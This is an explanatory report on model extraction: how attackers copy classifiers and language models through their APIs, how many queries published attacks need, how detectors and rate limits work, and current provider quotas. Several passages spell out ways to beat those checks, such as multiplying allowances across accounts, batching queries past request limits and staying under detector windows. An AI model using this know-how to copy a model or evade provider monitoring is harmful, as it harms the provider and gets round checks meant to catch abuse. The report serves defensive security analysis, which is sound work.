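# Query Limits on Machine-Learning APIs and the Early Detection of Model Extraction

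## How a model can be copied through its API

Model extraction is the copying of a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, without seeing the model itself. The attacker records the model's answers to many inputs and trains a second model, the substitute, to give the same answers. Any company that sells access to a model runs this risk, because answering inputs is the service it sells. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues tested extraction on commercial platforms in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), using models they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. Copying a digit classifier on Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested. Many targets are now large language models, and the volumes are far larger. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*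 (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese AI companies.

A query is one input that a client sends to the model, together with the model's answer. A client is one identity as the provider sees it, usually an account or an API key. One person or firm may control many clients.

### What the API returns and what stays hidden

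An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's program send an input to the provider's servers and receive the model's output. The simplest output is a label, such as "spam" or the digit 7. Many classifiers also return a probability for each possible label, called a confidence value. A language model returns text.

The owner withholds the model's parameters (the numbers set by training), the training data, and often the architecture and training method. When Tramèr and colleagues examined Google's prediction service, Google did not disclose which training algorithm the service used. Providers of language models may also withhold part of the output. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), users of Google's Gemini models typically see only a summary of the models' internal reasoning, and attackers have tried to make the models print all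 of it.

How much an answer gives away depends on its form. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, shows this most clearly. For an input x with d features, the model computes the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

where w is a list of d weights and β is a single constant. Rearranging gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β. The attacker knows x and p, so each query supplies one linear equation in the d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 random queries are enough, with high probability, to solve for all of them. A model with 20 features falls to 21 queries. If the API returns only the label, each answer shows merely on which side of a boundary the input lies. The label-only attacks that Tramèr and colleagues built still matched their targets on more than 99% of the input space, but for some model types they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

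Withholding probabilities helps much less when the model is a deep neural network. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) copied networks that recognise handwritten digits and traffic signs, and found that probabilities raised the copy's agreement with the original by at most three percentage points over labels alone. An API that returns only labels therefore still needs limits on the number and kind of queries a client sends.

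### The extraction loop

Most attacks on classifiers follow the same cycle, which Juuti and colleagues set out in general form:

1. The attacker collects a first set of inputs, the seeds. These may be a few real photographs or, at worst, random points.
2. The attacker sends the seeds to the target model and stores each answer beside its input.
3. The attacker picks an architecture and training settings, and trains a substitute model on the stored pairs.
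4. With the substitute as a guide, the attacker makes new inputs whose answers should be informative, often ones close to the boundary between two labels.
5. The attacker queries the new inputs, adds the answers to the store and retrains. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the query budget, the number of queries the attacker can afford, runs out.

In one attack that Juuti and colleagues replicated, the attacker starts with 100 digit images and doubles the set in every round. After ten rounds, the attacker has sent 2^10 × 100 = 102,400 queries, half of them in the last round. Detecting and blocking the attack in the first or second round would prevent nearly all of the planned queries.

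Attackers extracting a language model often skip the adaptive part. They collect many prompts in some field, record the target's responses and fine-tune a model on them. Anthropic also described attackers who used Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by scoring its attempts, and others who had Claude do the scoring. The prompts can look ordinary. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) uses as test cases four published attacks on language models, which drew their queries from Wikipedia-like text, reading-comprehension prompts and medical questions. A monitor that looks for artificial inputs, which step 4 produces in quantity, would find fewer of them in such traffic.

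Researchers usually measure the quality of a copy by how often it gives the same answer as the original. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) call this fidelity in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*; it is also commonly called agreement. The result depends on which inputs are tested. One attack, which Juuti and colleagues adapted from Tramèr's work, used no real images as queries. It produced the copy with the highest agreement on random pixel patterns, but that copy agreed with the original on only 6.3% of real handwritten digits after 102,400 queries.

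### What the attacker gains

The most obvious benefit of owning a good copy of a model is no longer having to pay for each query. A company can also sell the copy or build it into a rival product. Anthropic argues that copying lets competitors acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost, of developing them independently. A White House memorandum of April 2026, which Asia Times quoted, said that models from unauthorised campaigns do not match the original's full performance but still let foreign actors release products. Anthropic also warns that such copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against misuse.

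Attackers can also use a copy to prepare other attacks. Someone trying to get past a spam filter or malware detector can test inputs on the copy unobserved, then send the real system only those that worked on the copy. They can develop adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model answer wrongly, in the same way. Some copies also leak information about the original model's training data.

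These aims call for different copies, so no single figure measures how much an attacker has taken. Juuti and colleagues ran two attacks on the traffic-sign model, each with about 110,000 queries. The first copy agreed with the original on 62.5% of test images, but 27.5% of the adversarial examples prepared on it made the original give the wrong answer the attacker had chosen. The second copy agreed on 47.6% of test images, and 84.8% of its adversarial examples worked. A provider worried about a rival product would fear the first result more, while the operator of a driverless car would fear the second more.

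### Distillation with and without permission

Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. AI companies commonly distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and Google sells tools for this to its cloud customers. Distillation becomes extraction when the original model's owner has not consented. Google Threat Intelligence Group bases this distinction on Google's terms of service, which forbid distilling Gemini without permission. The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA took a similar position in a joint advisory in September 2026. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, they accepted distillation as a legitimate technique but objected to coordinated extraction, the misuse of accounts and attempts to evade providers' controls.

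This complicates monitoring, because consent is given in a contract, and the queries of a customer who has permission to distil may look exactly like those of a firm that has none. A company testing a model on thousands of similar questions before buying can also look much the same. A pattern of queries can show at most that someone seems to be collecting training data. To call it extraction, the provider also has to know who the client is and what the client has agreed to.

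### Ceilings, detectors and responses

A provider can control the volume of queries in three ways, and public accounts of "protection" often run them together.

A ceiling is a fixed limit that applies whatever the queries contain. It may be a rate limit (so many requests or tokens per minute, a token being a short piece of text), a quota (so many queries, or so much spending, per month) or a price. Under Anthropic's *Rate limits*, its API documentation in late 2026, an organisation on the standard entry tier may send 4,000 requests a minute to the Claude Opus 5.5 model and spend $500 a month. The rate limit sets the minimum time an attack takes, which would be about 26 minutes for the 102,400 queries of the digit attack. The monthly cap can prevent an attack from finishing that month, but it would stop this one only if the average query cost more than about half a cent.

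OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says in *Rate limits* that it sets these ceilings to prevent abuse (such as a flood of requests that overloads the service), give all customers fair access, and control the load on its servers. Providers did not design them mainly to prevent copying. Both companies count usage by organisation, so an attacker who controls ten organisations has ten allowances.

A detector is a procedure that examines the stream of queries and raises an alarm when the pattern looks like extraction. It has to work on patterns because a single query reveals so little. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any customer might send that prompt, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts look like extraction. Some detectors follow one client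 at a time, as PRADA does by measuring how far apart a client's successive queries lie. Others examine a traffic window, a batch of queries that may come from many clients at once.

After an alarm, a person or an automatic rule must still act to stop the extraction by closing the account, slowing it down, asking for proof of identity, or going to court. Google Threat Intelligence Group mentions disabling accounts, legal action, and real-time defences that make the attacker's student model worse. Each response would harm an innocent customer in a different way, and a mild one is easier to justify on weak evidence. If a provider says only that it "detected" a campaign, readers don't know how many answers the attacker had already collected or whether the accounts stayed open afterwards.

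### Error rates and the moment of the alarm

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of benign cases it flags, and its detection rate is the share of attack cases it flags. Liu, Guo and Dong tested their detector on windows of 1,500 queries. It flagged 0.3% of benign windows and 100% of windows in which every query came from an attacker.

If a provider runs a detector with those rates over 1,000 benign windows and 10 attacking ones, it raises 13 alarms, 3 of them false. If benign traffic grows to 100,000 windows while the attackers still fill 10, the detector raises 310 alarms, 300 of them false, though neither rate has changed. Because the two rates have different denominators, working out what share of alarms are real also requires knowing how rare attacks are.

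The unit used to count false positives matters just as much. Juuti and colleagues split each simulated benign client's 6,000 queries into 120 chunks of 50, and counted a false positive for every chunk with at least one alert. At one setting they measured a rate of 0.6%. Over 120 chunks, that is an average of 0.7 false positives per client, even though the rate looks close to the 0.3% per window that Liu and colleagues report. The rate per chunk doesn't show how the false positives were distributed among clients. If they were spread evenly, about half of ordinary clients would trigger an alert in their first 6,000 queries, but if they came from a few unusual clients, most customers would never notice.

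A detection rate also doesn't show how early a detector catches an attacker. A detector that flags every attacker only after the last query has a perfect detection rate but hasn't prevented any extraction. The natural measure of earliness is the number of queries the attacker sends before the alarm, because each answer is another training example. Elapsed time is a poorer measure, since an attacker who sends queries at half the speed learns just as much from each answer. A detector's design limits how few queries it can need before raising an alarm. PRADA makes no judgement until a client has sent about 100 queries, and a detector that judges queries in windows of 1,500 cannot raise an alarm before the 1,500th query if one client fills the window.

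The number of queries made before an alarm is of little use without knowing how good the attacker's copy is by then. PRADA flagged two attacks on the digit model after 120 and 130 queries. Both attackers had started with 10 real images of each digit. After training on the model's answers to those images alone, one attacker's substitute agreed with the original on 40% of test images and the other's on 83%. The difference came from how each attacker trained the substitute, which happens on the attacker's own machines. A third attack, which used no real images, made 5,560 queries before the alarm, but the delay did little harm because its copy was still nearly useless on real digits after 102,400 queries. A provider cannot tell from its query logs how good a copy is. To find out how good a copy could be when an alarm is raised at a given count, it has to train substitutes against its own model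 and measure them, and a more skilful attacker may still produce a better copy than those tests do.

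## How many queries deployed models accept

Even an undetected attacker can collect only as many answers as the provider allows, and that number varies widely. Some companies run a model only for their own staff and answer no outside queries, while others sell access to anyone with a payment card. A 2023 survey of people who build such systems covers the whole range, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish detailed limits for their language models.

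### A survey of 271 practitioners

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security*, checked whether the attacks that academics study assume conditions that real systems meet. They chose six kinds of attack, including model extraction, and listed what each requires of the attacker, such as access to the training data or the ability to send inputs and see the outputs. They then asked practitioners which of these requirements an outsider could meet on the practitioners' systems.

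The questionnaire had 43 questions, and ten people had tested it beforehand. Between 21 April and 6 July 2023, the researchers advertised it on Twitter and LinkedIn, wrote to personal contacts, and approached members of online communities for machine-learning engineers. They accepted late answers for another week. They did not pay participants or send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools like ChatGPT. Participants with several projects had to pick one and answer for that. Of the 271 practitioners who took part, 201 answered every question and 70 answered some.

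At least two thirds of the participants lived in Europe or North America. About a third worked in companies with fewer than 50 employees, and 28.4% in companies with more than 1,000. Health care, cybersecurity and the car industry were well represented. Of the participants, 51.7% had models in production. Most of the others were still developing a model, moving one into production or deciding what to use one for.

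Grosse and colleagues consider the sample representative because its mix of ages, genders and degrees resembles that of a much larger survey of data scientists. This is somewhat reassuring, but people of similar age and education can run very different systems.

### What they answered

One question asked how many queries a third party could make. The head counts below follow from the percentages that Grosse and colleagues published.

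| Queries a third party may make | Practitioners | Share of all 271 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 42 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 13 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 20 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 3 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 42 | 15.6% |
| No answer | 52 | 19.1% |

Parts of the paper's text swap the figures for "under 100" and "unlimited". This makes no difference, since 15.5% and 15.6% of 271 both round to 42 people.

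The sample includes 120 models (about 44%) that accept queries and for which practitioners gave an answer. Of these, 42 (35%) had no query limit, another 42 (35%) allowed fewer than 100 queries, and 36 (30%) had a limit of 100 or more.

The data only loosely fit Grosse and colleagues' description of access in practice as "all-or-nothing", in which an outsider gets either a handful of queries or as many as they like. None of the three middle bands is large, but together they contain nearly as many models as either extreme. With only 120 models, a share of 35% would have a sampling error of about nine percentage points either way even in a random sample, so the gap between 30% and 35% could easily be chance. The wide range of query limits is a more reliable finding. Two companies that both say outsiders can query their model may differ by a factor of a thousand or more in how many queries they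 will answer.

Some of the 99 models in the "none" row may accept a few queries. The printed questionnaire has no option for "none", and its lowest option is "fewer than 10". The paper also mentions three groups of models, together 26.3% of the sample, that allowed fewer than 10 queries. The "under 100" row holds only 15.5% of the sample, so many of these models, and probably all, must be in the "none" row. This matters little for extraction, because ten answers are enough to copy only the very simplest models.

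When asked about access rather than query numbers, 48.1% of participants said that outsiders could not query their model, and 39.5% said that outsiders could. Extraction also requires seeing the model's outputs, and 35.3% of the sample allowed outsiders both to send inputs and to see outputs. In 4.1% of the sample, outsiders could get the model itself, so they would not need to extract it. Extraction was therefore possible in principle for perhaps a third of these systems, and for those the number of permitted queries mattered.

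### What the question left open

Practitioners had to say how many outputs a third party could query "during the entire time the model is available", so their answers don't capture limits per minute or per month, which are the kind that commercial APIs mostly use. A service that accepts 60 requests a minute, with no cap on the total, can answer 86,400 a day for as long as it runs, and its engineer could truthfully choose "unconstrained". Likewise, a quota of 10,000 queries a month adds up to 120,000 in a year. The survey therefore can't show how many of the 42 "unlimited" models had a rate limit.

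"A third party" is also ambiguous, since it could mean all outsiders together or each customer separately. If the limit is per customer, someone with several accounts can make several times as many queries. The question doesn't mention price either. A model that costs a dollar per query and a free one could both count as unlimited, although 50,000 answers from the first would cost an attacker $50,000.

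Many participants may not have known the answer, and the instructions allowed "educated guesses" for this group of questions. Around 40% did not yet have a model in production, so some of them must have been describing plans. Nobody checked the answers against a real system. Grosse and colleagues note that self-reports cover only the channels practitioners know about, and that real exposure may be higher.

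They also acknowledge that the sample leans towards Europe and includes only English speakers. They estimate a margin of error of about 6% for the full sample, but this assumes random sampling, and they recruited through their own networks and online communities. The figures are also dated, because in mid-2023 most companies had not yet built products on language models, and many participants worked with small tabular data sets. The survey describes the many specialised models inside ordinary companies better than it describes the language-model services that attackers have since targeted on a large scale.

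The authors found no statistically significant relationship between the number of permitted queries and any of seven characteristics: the practitioner's knowledge of AI, of security and of AI security, the size of the company and of the team, how far along the company was with AI, and whether the project involved an expert in the subject. The number of queries also did not vary with the size of the model's inputs, which the authors used as a rough measure of complexity.

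The most likely explanation, which Grosse and colleagues also suggest, is that a model's openness depends on the business model and the application. Their earlier survey of 139 practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), fits with this. It asked which attacks participants had encountered or feared, and those who dismissed an attack as irrelevant often did so because of how they used or deployed the model. A hospital's internal model may be hard to copy simply because no outsider has a reason to use it. If the hospital later sells access, that protection disappears unless someone deliberately adds a limit.

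### Do published attacks need more than real models allow?

Grosse and colleagues compared the answers with the query counts in 40 extraction papers. They took the counts from an earlier review by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022). Five of the attacks needed fewer than 100 queries, nine needed 100 to 1,000, sixteen needed 1,000 to 100,000, and ten needed more.

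Of the 40 papers, 25 study attacks that use between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only 33 of the 271 practitioners reported a limit in that range. From this, the paper concludes that most attack research studies "infrequent numbers of queries" and urges researchers to develop attacks that need fewer, ideally under 100.

However, this comparison is between the minimum number of queries an attack needs and the maximum a model allows, which do not have to fall in the same band. A model with no limit accepts an attack of 20,000 queries as well as one of 50. The relevant count is the number of models that allow at least as many queries as the attack needs. The survey gives limits only in bands, so this count is a range. The 45 models with a limit above 100,000 or no limit would certainly accept an attack that needs between 1,000 and 100,000 queries, and the 20 with a limit in that band might.

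| Queries the attack needs | Extraction papers, of 40 | Models that would accept it, of the 120 open to queries |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 5 | 78 to 120 (65–100%) |
| 100 to 1,000 | 9 | 65 to 78 (54–65%) |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 16 | 45 to 65 (38–54%) |
| Over 100,000 | 10 | 42 to 45 (35–38%) |

On average across the 40 papers, an attack would fit within the query limits of 44% to 58% of the models that accept queries. Of all the practitioners in the sample, 78 (about 29%) ran models that allowed at least 100 queries.

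Grosse and colleagues themselves note that an attack needing fewer than 100 queries would also work on models with higher limits. They don't extend this point to mid-sized attacks, where it considerably weakens their criticism. In 2023, a large minority of open models would have allowed the 20,000 queries that some researchers assume. Attacks that need fewer queries would still work on more models, so the advice to study them is sound. But providers shouldn't conclude from the survey that attacks using tens of thousands of queries are unrealistic.

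The paper replies that limits are easy to add, so an assessment of an attack should not depend on a setting that the operator could change tomorrow. Any single operator that learns of an extraction attempt can indeed cap an unlimited model the same day. But the same argument applies to the strict models, whose operators can relax a limit just as easily when a large customer asks for more.

The query counts on the attack side are uncertain too. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a later review of 47 papers on copying image classifiers, distinguishes two numbers that researchers often confuse: the number of queries an attack needs before the copy stops improving, and the query budget, which may be limited by money, the API's limits or a monitor. Papers often report the most queries the researchers chose to send, and the attack might have succeeded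 with fewer. If so, the table above understates how many models were exposed.

A query count also ignores the size of the target model. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* warns that query counts are comparable only between models of the same size, since larger models generally take more queries to extract. A limit of 100 queries would protect a large image classifier well, but not the 20-feature logistic regression that can be extracted with 21. A company therefore can't tell whether its limit is low enough by comparing it with other companies' limits.

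Two years after the 2023 survey, Oliynyk and colleagues cited it as evidence that outsiders can't query a model at all in most cases. "None" was the most common answer to the survey's question about the number of queries allowed, but it made up only 99 of the 219 answers (45%). Oliynyk and colleagues also judged that attacks needing millions of queries are probably useless in practice. The 42 models without any limit had no cap to stop such an attack, so their operators would have had to rely on the cost of the queries or on noticing the traffic.

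Limits can also give people a reason to copy a model. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* lists escaping daily caps and fees among the motives for extraction. A customer who regularly hits a quota has more to gain from owning a copy than one who never does.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow in late 2026

The large language-model services are at the upper end of the survey's range because neither company's documentation sets a lifetime query limit for a client. Both companies instead limit requests and tokens per minute and spending per month, with higher limits for clients in higher tiers.

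The table gives the standard limits in late November 2026 for OpenAI's Astra, Sol and Terra models and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The last two columns are a worked example, which assumes that a query has 500 tokens of input and 500 of output (a few paragraphs each way), OpenAI counts it as 1,000 tokens, and it costs one cent.

| Tier | Spending per month | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | Queries a month at one cent | Time to send them at full speed |
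|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Build | $500 | 5,000 | 1 million | 50,000 | 50 minutes |
| OpenAI Launch | $5,000 | 10,000 | 4 million | 500,000 | 2 hours |
| OpenAI Grow | $200,000 | 15,000 | 40 million | 20 million | 22 hours |
| Anthropic Start | $500 | 4,000 | 2 million in, 400,000 out | 50,000 | 1 hour |
| Anthropic Build | $1,000 | 10,000 | 5 million in, 1 million out | 100,000 | 50 minutes |
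| Anthropic Scale | $200,000 | 13,000 | 10 million in, 2 million out | 20 million | 3.5 days |

In every row, the monthly spending cap is the limit that restricts a determined collector. A client on Anthropic's Start tier could send 800 such queries a minute before reaching the output-token limit, which takes effect well before the request limit. At that rate, the client would reach the $500 cap in about an hour and have to wait until the next month. Without the cap, the client could send about 35 million queries in 30 days.

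The number of queries a spending cap allows depends on their price. If the average query costs a tenth of a cent, as it might with short inputs and a cheap model, each monthly figure in the table becomes ten times larger. A provider that cuts its prices without lowering the cap therefore lets every client collect more answers.

The cap on the top tiers is too high to prevent copying. The campaigns that Anthropic reported involved about 16 million exchanges. At one cent each, these would cost about $160,000, which a single organisation on either company's highest standard tier could spend within a month. The cap is this high because an honest customer with a busy product can have just as large a bill.

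### How a client moves up

The two companies promote clients differently. OpenAI upgrades an organisation automatically once its total credit purchases reach $5 for the Build tier, $100 for Launch and $500 for Grow. Buying $500 of credit raises the monthly allowance from $500 to $200,000. OpenAI also has a free tier with a usage limit of $100 a month.

Anthropic assigns tiers automatically according to an organisation's usage history and standing, and clients can ask for higher limits. New organisations may start on an Evaluation tier, below the published limits, until they build a record. The company describes these low starting limits as part of its fraud and abuse prevention. This design seems better for slowing extraction than tiers that clients can buy immediately, because building a history takes time, during which the provider can watch the account. How much it helps depends on how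 low the starting limits are and how quickly they rise, but the documentation doesn't include either figure. Above the Scale tier, clients can negotiate individual terms with no monthly cap.

OpenAI also limits how quickly traffic may grow. Once a client sends a million input tokens a minute, it should increase its traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. A client on the Grow tier would need about 75 minutes to reach the full rate assumed in the table. This limit prevents sudden surges but adds little time to a collection effort that lasts for days.

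### Why requests per minute can mislead

One request can contain several questions and answers. OpenAI advises customers who run out of requests but have tokens left to put several tasks into each request. A provider that counts only requests will then underestimate how many answers a client has received. Tokens are a better measure, and output tokens are better still, because a substitute model learns from the text the original model returns. Anthropic limits input and output tokens separately. Only the input limit excludes text already stored from an earlier request, so a client that repeats the same long instructions can send far more input than the stated limit.

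Both companies also accept large batches of requests that need no immediate reply. On Anthropic's lowest standard tier, one batch can contain 100,000 requests, and 200,000 can wait in the queue at once. Batch limits are separate from those for ordinary traffic, so calculating how many answers a client can collect requires adding up every such channel. Most of Anthropic's models also have separate limits, so a client can use several at full speed at once, although a single spending cap covers them all.

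### How quickly the limits change

Published limits go out of date quickly. In October 2025, one table in Anthropic's documentation listed limits of 50 requests, 30,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens a minute for its Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 models. By November 2026, the lowest standard tier allowed 1,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute for later models in the same series. With answers of 500 tokens, 100,000 queries would have taken more than four days under the earlier limits but take about two hours under the later ones, if the client can afford them and the spending cap allows it.

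OpenAI has also loosened its limits. In a post on his software blog, *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*, Willison noted that the company had raised the limit on GPT-5's lowest paid tier from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute. The highest tier, which allowed 40 million tokens a minute, then required $1,000 of spending. As of late 2026, the lowest paid tier allows a million tokens a minute, and a client reaches 40 million after buying $500 of credit.

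An extraction study that used a query budget from a provider's 2025 documentation may assume an attacker who sends queries far more slowly than a paying customer now can. A company that decided in 2025 that the rate limit was enough protection may have relied on the same outdated assumption.

### Models behind other companies' products

Many companies like those in the survey now build on someone else's language model and offer the result to their own users. OpenAI or Anthropic then sees one organisation, however many people use the product, and its allowance has to cover them all. A single user could consume a large share of it. OpenAI recommends that its customers set a limit for each of their users per day, week or month, and consider a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds it. The company running the product can do this better than the model's owner, because it knows its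 individual users and what normal use of its product looks like. A tutoring app whose pupils ask 30 questions a day could set a daily limit of 200 without inconveniencing them, and one account would then need 500 days to collect 100,000 answers.

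## How many queries a copy takes and what a fixed ceiling can stop

How much protection a 500-day wait for 100,000 answers gives depends on the model. An attacker can copy some models exactly with 21 answers, while some published attacks on other models use 20 million.

### Copying a simple model exactly

Logistic regression takes the fewest queries to copy if the API returns probabilities. A model with d features takes about d + 1 queries, one for each weight and one for the constant β. Suppose a model has 20 features and returns a probability of 0.2 when all of them are zero. Then β = ln(0.2 / 0.8), or about −1.39. If the model returns 0.5 when the first feature is 1 and the others are zero, the first weight plus β equals ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0, so the first weight is about 1.39. Nineteen more queries, each setting a different feature to 1 and the rest to zero, give the other weights, for a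 total of 21 queries.

Tramèr and colleagues extracted logistic regressions trained on a range of data sets with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies were exact for practical purposes, with probabilities that differed from the originals' by less than a billionth. The amount of training data made no difference, because the attacker only has to solve for the model's weights.

No usable ceiling prevents an extraction that needs only 21 queries. The attacker can choose all 21 inputs in advance and send them as one batch, so a limit on requests per minute does not stop the attack. A detector such as PRADA, which needs about 100 queries before it can flag an attack, would miss it. A lifetime cap of 20 queries would leave the attacker one equation short of solving for the model's parameters, but few customers would pay for a model they could query only 20 times.

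When a service returned only labels, Tramèr and colleagues needed 827 queries on average to match linear models on more than 99% of inputs, about 20 times as many as with probabilities. Explanations make copying easier. A lender might tell a rejected applicant the smallest change to the application that would have led to approval, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) proved that one such answer can reveal an entire linear model if the service measures the size of the change with a differentiable (smooth) distance formula. With some other formulas, the number of queries needed grows in proportion to the number of features, so for such a service the choice of formula matters more than any limit on queries.

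Models with more unknowns take more queries to copy. Tramèr and colleagues used 11,125 queries to copy a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, and the copy agreed with the original 99.96% of the time. With only 1,112 queries, agreement was 98.2%. A decision tree with 26 leaves took 1,150 queries to copy, and one with 318 leaves took 29,609.

How low a ceiling must be also depends on the attacker's goal. In one study, the target model recognised the faces of 40 people. The researchers estimated that reconstructing a recognisable picture of all 40 by querying the model directly would take about 800,000 queries. Copying the model first took 41,216, and the attacker could then reconstruct the pictures offline. A ceiling based on the direct attack would have been about 20 times too high to prevent the copying.

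### Image classifiers

A deep network has far too many parameters for an attacker to solve for each one. Instead, the attacker trains a substitute on the network's answers. The substitute only approximates the original, and how closely it does so depends heavily on what images the attacker has.

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, measured this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. The target in the table below classified 97.1% of test photographs correctly and returned only labels. Each substitute started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large public photo collection. The figures show how often the substitute agreed with the target on 10,000 test photographs.

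| Queries | With the target's own training photographs | With similar photographs | With computer-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.7% | 73.4% | 67.1% |
| 5,000 | 88.9% | 84.1% | 72.1% |
| 10,000 | 92.3% | 86.4% | 70.6% |
| 20,000 | 94.1% | 89.1% | 69.2% |
| 45,000 | 95.4% | 91.8% | 74.0% |

The first thousand answers improve a copy far more than any later thousand. An attacker with similar photographs, the most plausible of the three cases, reaches 73% with 1,000 queries and gains only another 18 points from the next 44,000. A ceiling therefore has to take effect very early to prevent a rough copy, but it can more easily prevent a close one.

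Those first 1,000 queries are useful partly because the attacker starts with the free ImageNet network. When Oliynyk and colleagues trained a smaller substitute from scratch on the target's own photographs, it agreed with the target on only 48% of test images after 1,000 queries, but on 90% after 45,000. A safe ceiling therefore depends on the data sets and pre-trained networks an attacker can download, as well as on the provider's own model. A ceiling that is low enough now may become too high as those data sets and networks improve.

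The attackers who used generated images would also have overestimated their success. Their best copy agreed with the target on 97.5% of the generated images held out for testing, but on only 74.0% of real photographs.

Juuti and colleagues found the same flattening on other tasks. With 50 real images of each digit, or 500 queries, their copy of the digit classifier agreed with the original on 93% of test images. An attack that started with 100 real images and synthesised the rest used 102,400 queries to reach 97.9%. The traffic-sign classifier was harder to copy. An attack with 2,150 real images reached 47% agreement, and attacks with about 110,000 queries reached at most 62.5%.

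Researchers still use 102,400 queries as a standard budget. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) gives this budget to attackers who see only labels. One of them sends each input five times and keeps the most common label, in case the target's answers vary, which leaves only 20,480 distinct inputs. Some randomness in the answers can therefore reduce the number of distinct inputs an attacker can use, without lowering any customer's query limit, but it also makes the answers customers get less consistent.

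Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed experiments from 47 papers. In most of these experiments, attackers sent fewer than 50,000 queries, usually between 0.01 and 1 for each image in the target's training set. At that rate, the owner of a classifier trained on 50,000 images should prepare for attacks of 500 to 50,000 queries. This range is a rough guide, because some of the attacks may have needed fewer queries than they used.

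### Attacks without real images

Attackers who have no suitable images train a second network, a generator, to produce inputs that should be informative, and they use far more queries. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) set budgets of 2 million queries for a classifier of photographed house numbers, where the copy reached 95.2% accuracy, and 20 million for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

Later methods need fewer. *CaBaGe* (2024) describes an attack on a classifier with 100 categories that needed about 2.4 million queries to match what an earlier method had achieved with 10 million, if the target returned probabilities. With labels only, it took about 6 million to match the earlier method's result. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, also used labels only:

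| Target | Queries | Accuracy of the copy | Accuracy of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.2 million | 90.3% | 95.1% |
| House numbers | 2 million | 95.7% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 categories | 10 million | 85.2% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 categories | 10 million | 56.4% | 77.3% |

These results depend on details of the set-up. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) reports that the 2020 attack came within a few percentage points of its CIFAR-10 target after 20 million queries. When Nguyen and colleagues ran it with 30 million, the copy reached only 59.1%. They did not adjust the target's data to the generator's output range, which may explain part of the difference.

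An attacker without real images also can't tell when to stop. In one run of an earlier method, Nguyen and colleagues found that the copy was 51% accurate after 7.4 million queries and 74% accurate after 8.8 million, and its accuracy kept rising and falling. If a provider cuts off such an attack, the quality of the copy depends partly on chance.

Only an attacker with very poor resources needs millions of queries. Nguyen and colleagues' method took about 2 million to reach 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, 45,000 queries with images from Stable Diffusion produced copies with 74% to 79% accuracy. The targets differed somewhat, but the accuracy was similar with over 40 times fewer queries. Because anyone can download an image generator like Stable Diffusion, providers of classifiers for everyday objects should plan for attacks that use tens of thousands of queries. Larger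 numbers are more realistic for specialised inputs that no public generator can imitate, such as industrial sensor readings.

### Language models

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of language models that OpenAI was selling at the time. This layer is a matrix that turns the model's internal state, a list of h numbers, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Because h is much smaller than the vocabulary, at most h of these score lists can be linearly independent. The researchers reconstructed slightly more than h lists and counted the independent ones, which gave them h, the model's width. The same data gave them the matrix, up to an unknown linear transformation.

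For OpenAI's ada model, finding the width (1,024) took fewer than 2 million queries and cost about $1. Extracting the whole matrix took fewer than 20 million queries and cost $4. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, finding the width cost $200 and $800. The researchers estimated that extracting the matrix would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it. OpenAI had given permission and confirmed the widths. The result was precise but had little direct use, since one layer cannot run as a language model on its own.

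The attack relied on two optional API features, one that reported the probabilities of the most likely tokens and one that let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. After Carlini and colleagues told the companies, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested several such changes, including a ban on using both features in one request, because the attack is ten times cheaper with both. They also considered limiting how often a customer could adjust token probabilities for the same prompt, but saw serious drawbacks. The provider would have to track every customer's queries, and it would have to pool queries across accounts to stop an attacker who has several, which creates privacy risks.

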